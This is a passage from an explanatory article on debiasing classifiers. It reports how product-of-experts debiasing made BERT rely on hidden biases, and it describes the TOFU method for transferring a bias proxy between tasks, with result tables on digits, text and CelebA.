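| Task | Hidden bias, no debiasing | Hidden bias, PoE | Accuracy, no debiasing | Accuracy, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
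| Which first number is greater | 0.53 | 0.60 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which sum is greater | 0.61 | 0.63 | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 0.99 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Resolving pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 50.6% |

PoE removed the targeted bias almost perfectly, but in most cases the model did not learn the task any better. On divisibility and pronouns, ordinary BERT scored at chance without the biases. Once PoE had made the targeted bias useless, the hidden bias was the only feature left that BERT could learn, and BERT relied on it almost completely.

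Task difficulty is only part of the explanation. BERT was perfect on the logic task without debiasing, but reweighting still raised its reliance on the hidden bias from 0.64 to 0.90. Confidence regularisation had a milder effect, slightly reducing reliance on the hidden bias on three of the six datasets but often leaving some of the targeted bias.

Ravichander and colleagues show with artificial biases that a model can improve on a test set for a known bias while relying more on an unknown one, even if the proxy for the known bias is exact. Real data may offer fewer convenient shortcuts for a model to switch to.

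The experiments used only BERT. These tasks might be easy for a stronger language model, which could make it less likely to switch. The broader comparisons by Shrestha et al., Yang et al. and Bell et al. don't cover large language models, reward models (which score another model's outputs during training) or current vision-language models either. Yang et al. found that pretraining image networks on larger datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy. Newer models may therefore have higher worst-group accuracy before debiasing, which would leave less room for improvement.

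### Transferring the proxy itself

A debiased model's features can fail badly on a second task that has the same bias. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, trained a network to classify coloured odd digits without relying on colour, then reused its features in a new classifier for even digits. On test data where the colour correlation no longer held, accuracy was 70.9% on the odd digits but 14.4% on the even ones. The features evidently still contained colour information, which the new classifier used.

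Bao and colleagues therefore transfer the bias instead of the debiased features. Their method, TOFU, assumes that the source task has data from at least two environments and that the target task has only inputs and labels.

1. Train a classifier on one source environment and test it on another. If it relies on colour, its mistakes will be mostly digits with an unexpected colour.
2. Within each class, learn a representation in which examples with the same outcome (both correct or both incorrect) are closer together than examples with different outcomes.
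3. Use this representation to cluster the target examples within each class, and train the target model with group DRO on the clusters.

The representation minimises

max(0, δ + ‖z̄₁ − z̄₂‖² − ‖z̄₁ − z̄₃‖²),

where z̄₁ and z̄₂ are average features of two batches that the classifier got right, z̄₃ is the average for a batch it got wrong, and δ is a margin. Comparing only examples of the same class keeps the source label out of the representation, which would otherwise be useless for the target.

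The experiments covered 12 pairs of tasks using digits, beer reviews, medical abstracts and birds. They required no bias labels for the target task, because the validation data had the same bias as the training data.

| Method | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the target | 55.2% |
| Reusing the debiased source features | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning the debiased source model | 55.8% |
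| Training on both tasks together | 56.4% |
| TOFU | 79.3% |
| Group DRO with true bias labels | 79.6% |

TOFU performs nearly as well as using the true labels, which is strong evidence that a proxy can transfer. However, the two tasks in each pair share the same bias, and Bao and colleagues inserted that bias themselves in the digits and beer reviews.

CelebA is a more realistic test. The source task was to detect eyeglasses, with younger and older people as the two environments. The target task was to recognise blond hair, with training data from older people only. Bao and colleagues averaged worst-group accuracy over 38 other attributes. TOFU reached 84.86%, compared with 61.01% for ordinary training and 66.80% for the next-best method. GEORGE, which also applies group DRO to clusters but has no source task, reached 63.34%, so clustering and group DRO alone don't explain the gain. LfF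 reached only 42.52%, the third time it has failed on CelebA in other researchers' comparisons.

TOFU's clusters were still far from the true groups. The share of men differed by 14 percentage points between clusters, compared with 2 points between the groups that EIIL found. A rough proxy was enough for a large gain, as it was for JTT on Waterbirds.

TOFU requires the bias to differ in strength between the source environments, because otherwise the classifier's mistakes will not reveal it. Bao and colleagues say that the method does not apply if the two tasks have entirely different biases, but they argue that shared biases are common, since gender bias appears in many language tasks. Their theorem assumes that the spurious and legitimate features are independent given the label. It does not account for label noise, although TOFU still worked on digits with a quarter of the labels changed.

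Finally, the shared feature must be irrelevant to the target label. If the source task is to recognise digits and the target task is to sort tomatoes by ripeness, TOFU would treat colour as a bias in both, even though colour indicates ripeness. The source environments show which features were unreliable in the source task, but someone who knows the target task must judge whether they are spurious there too.
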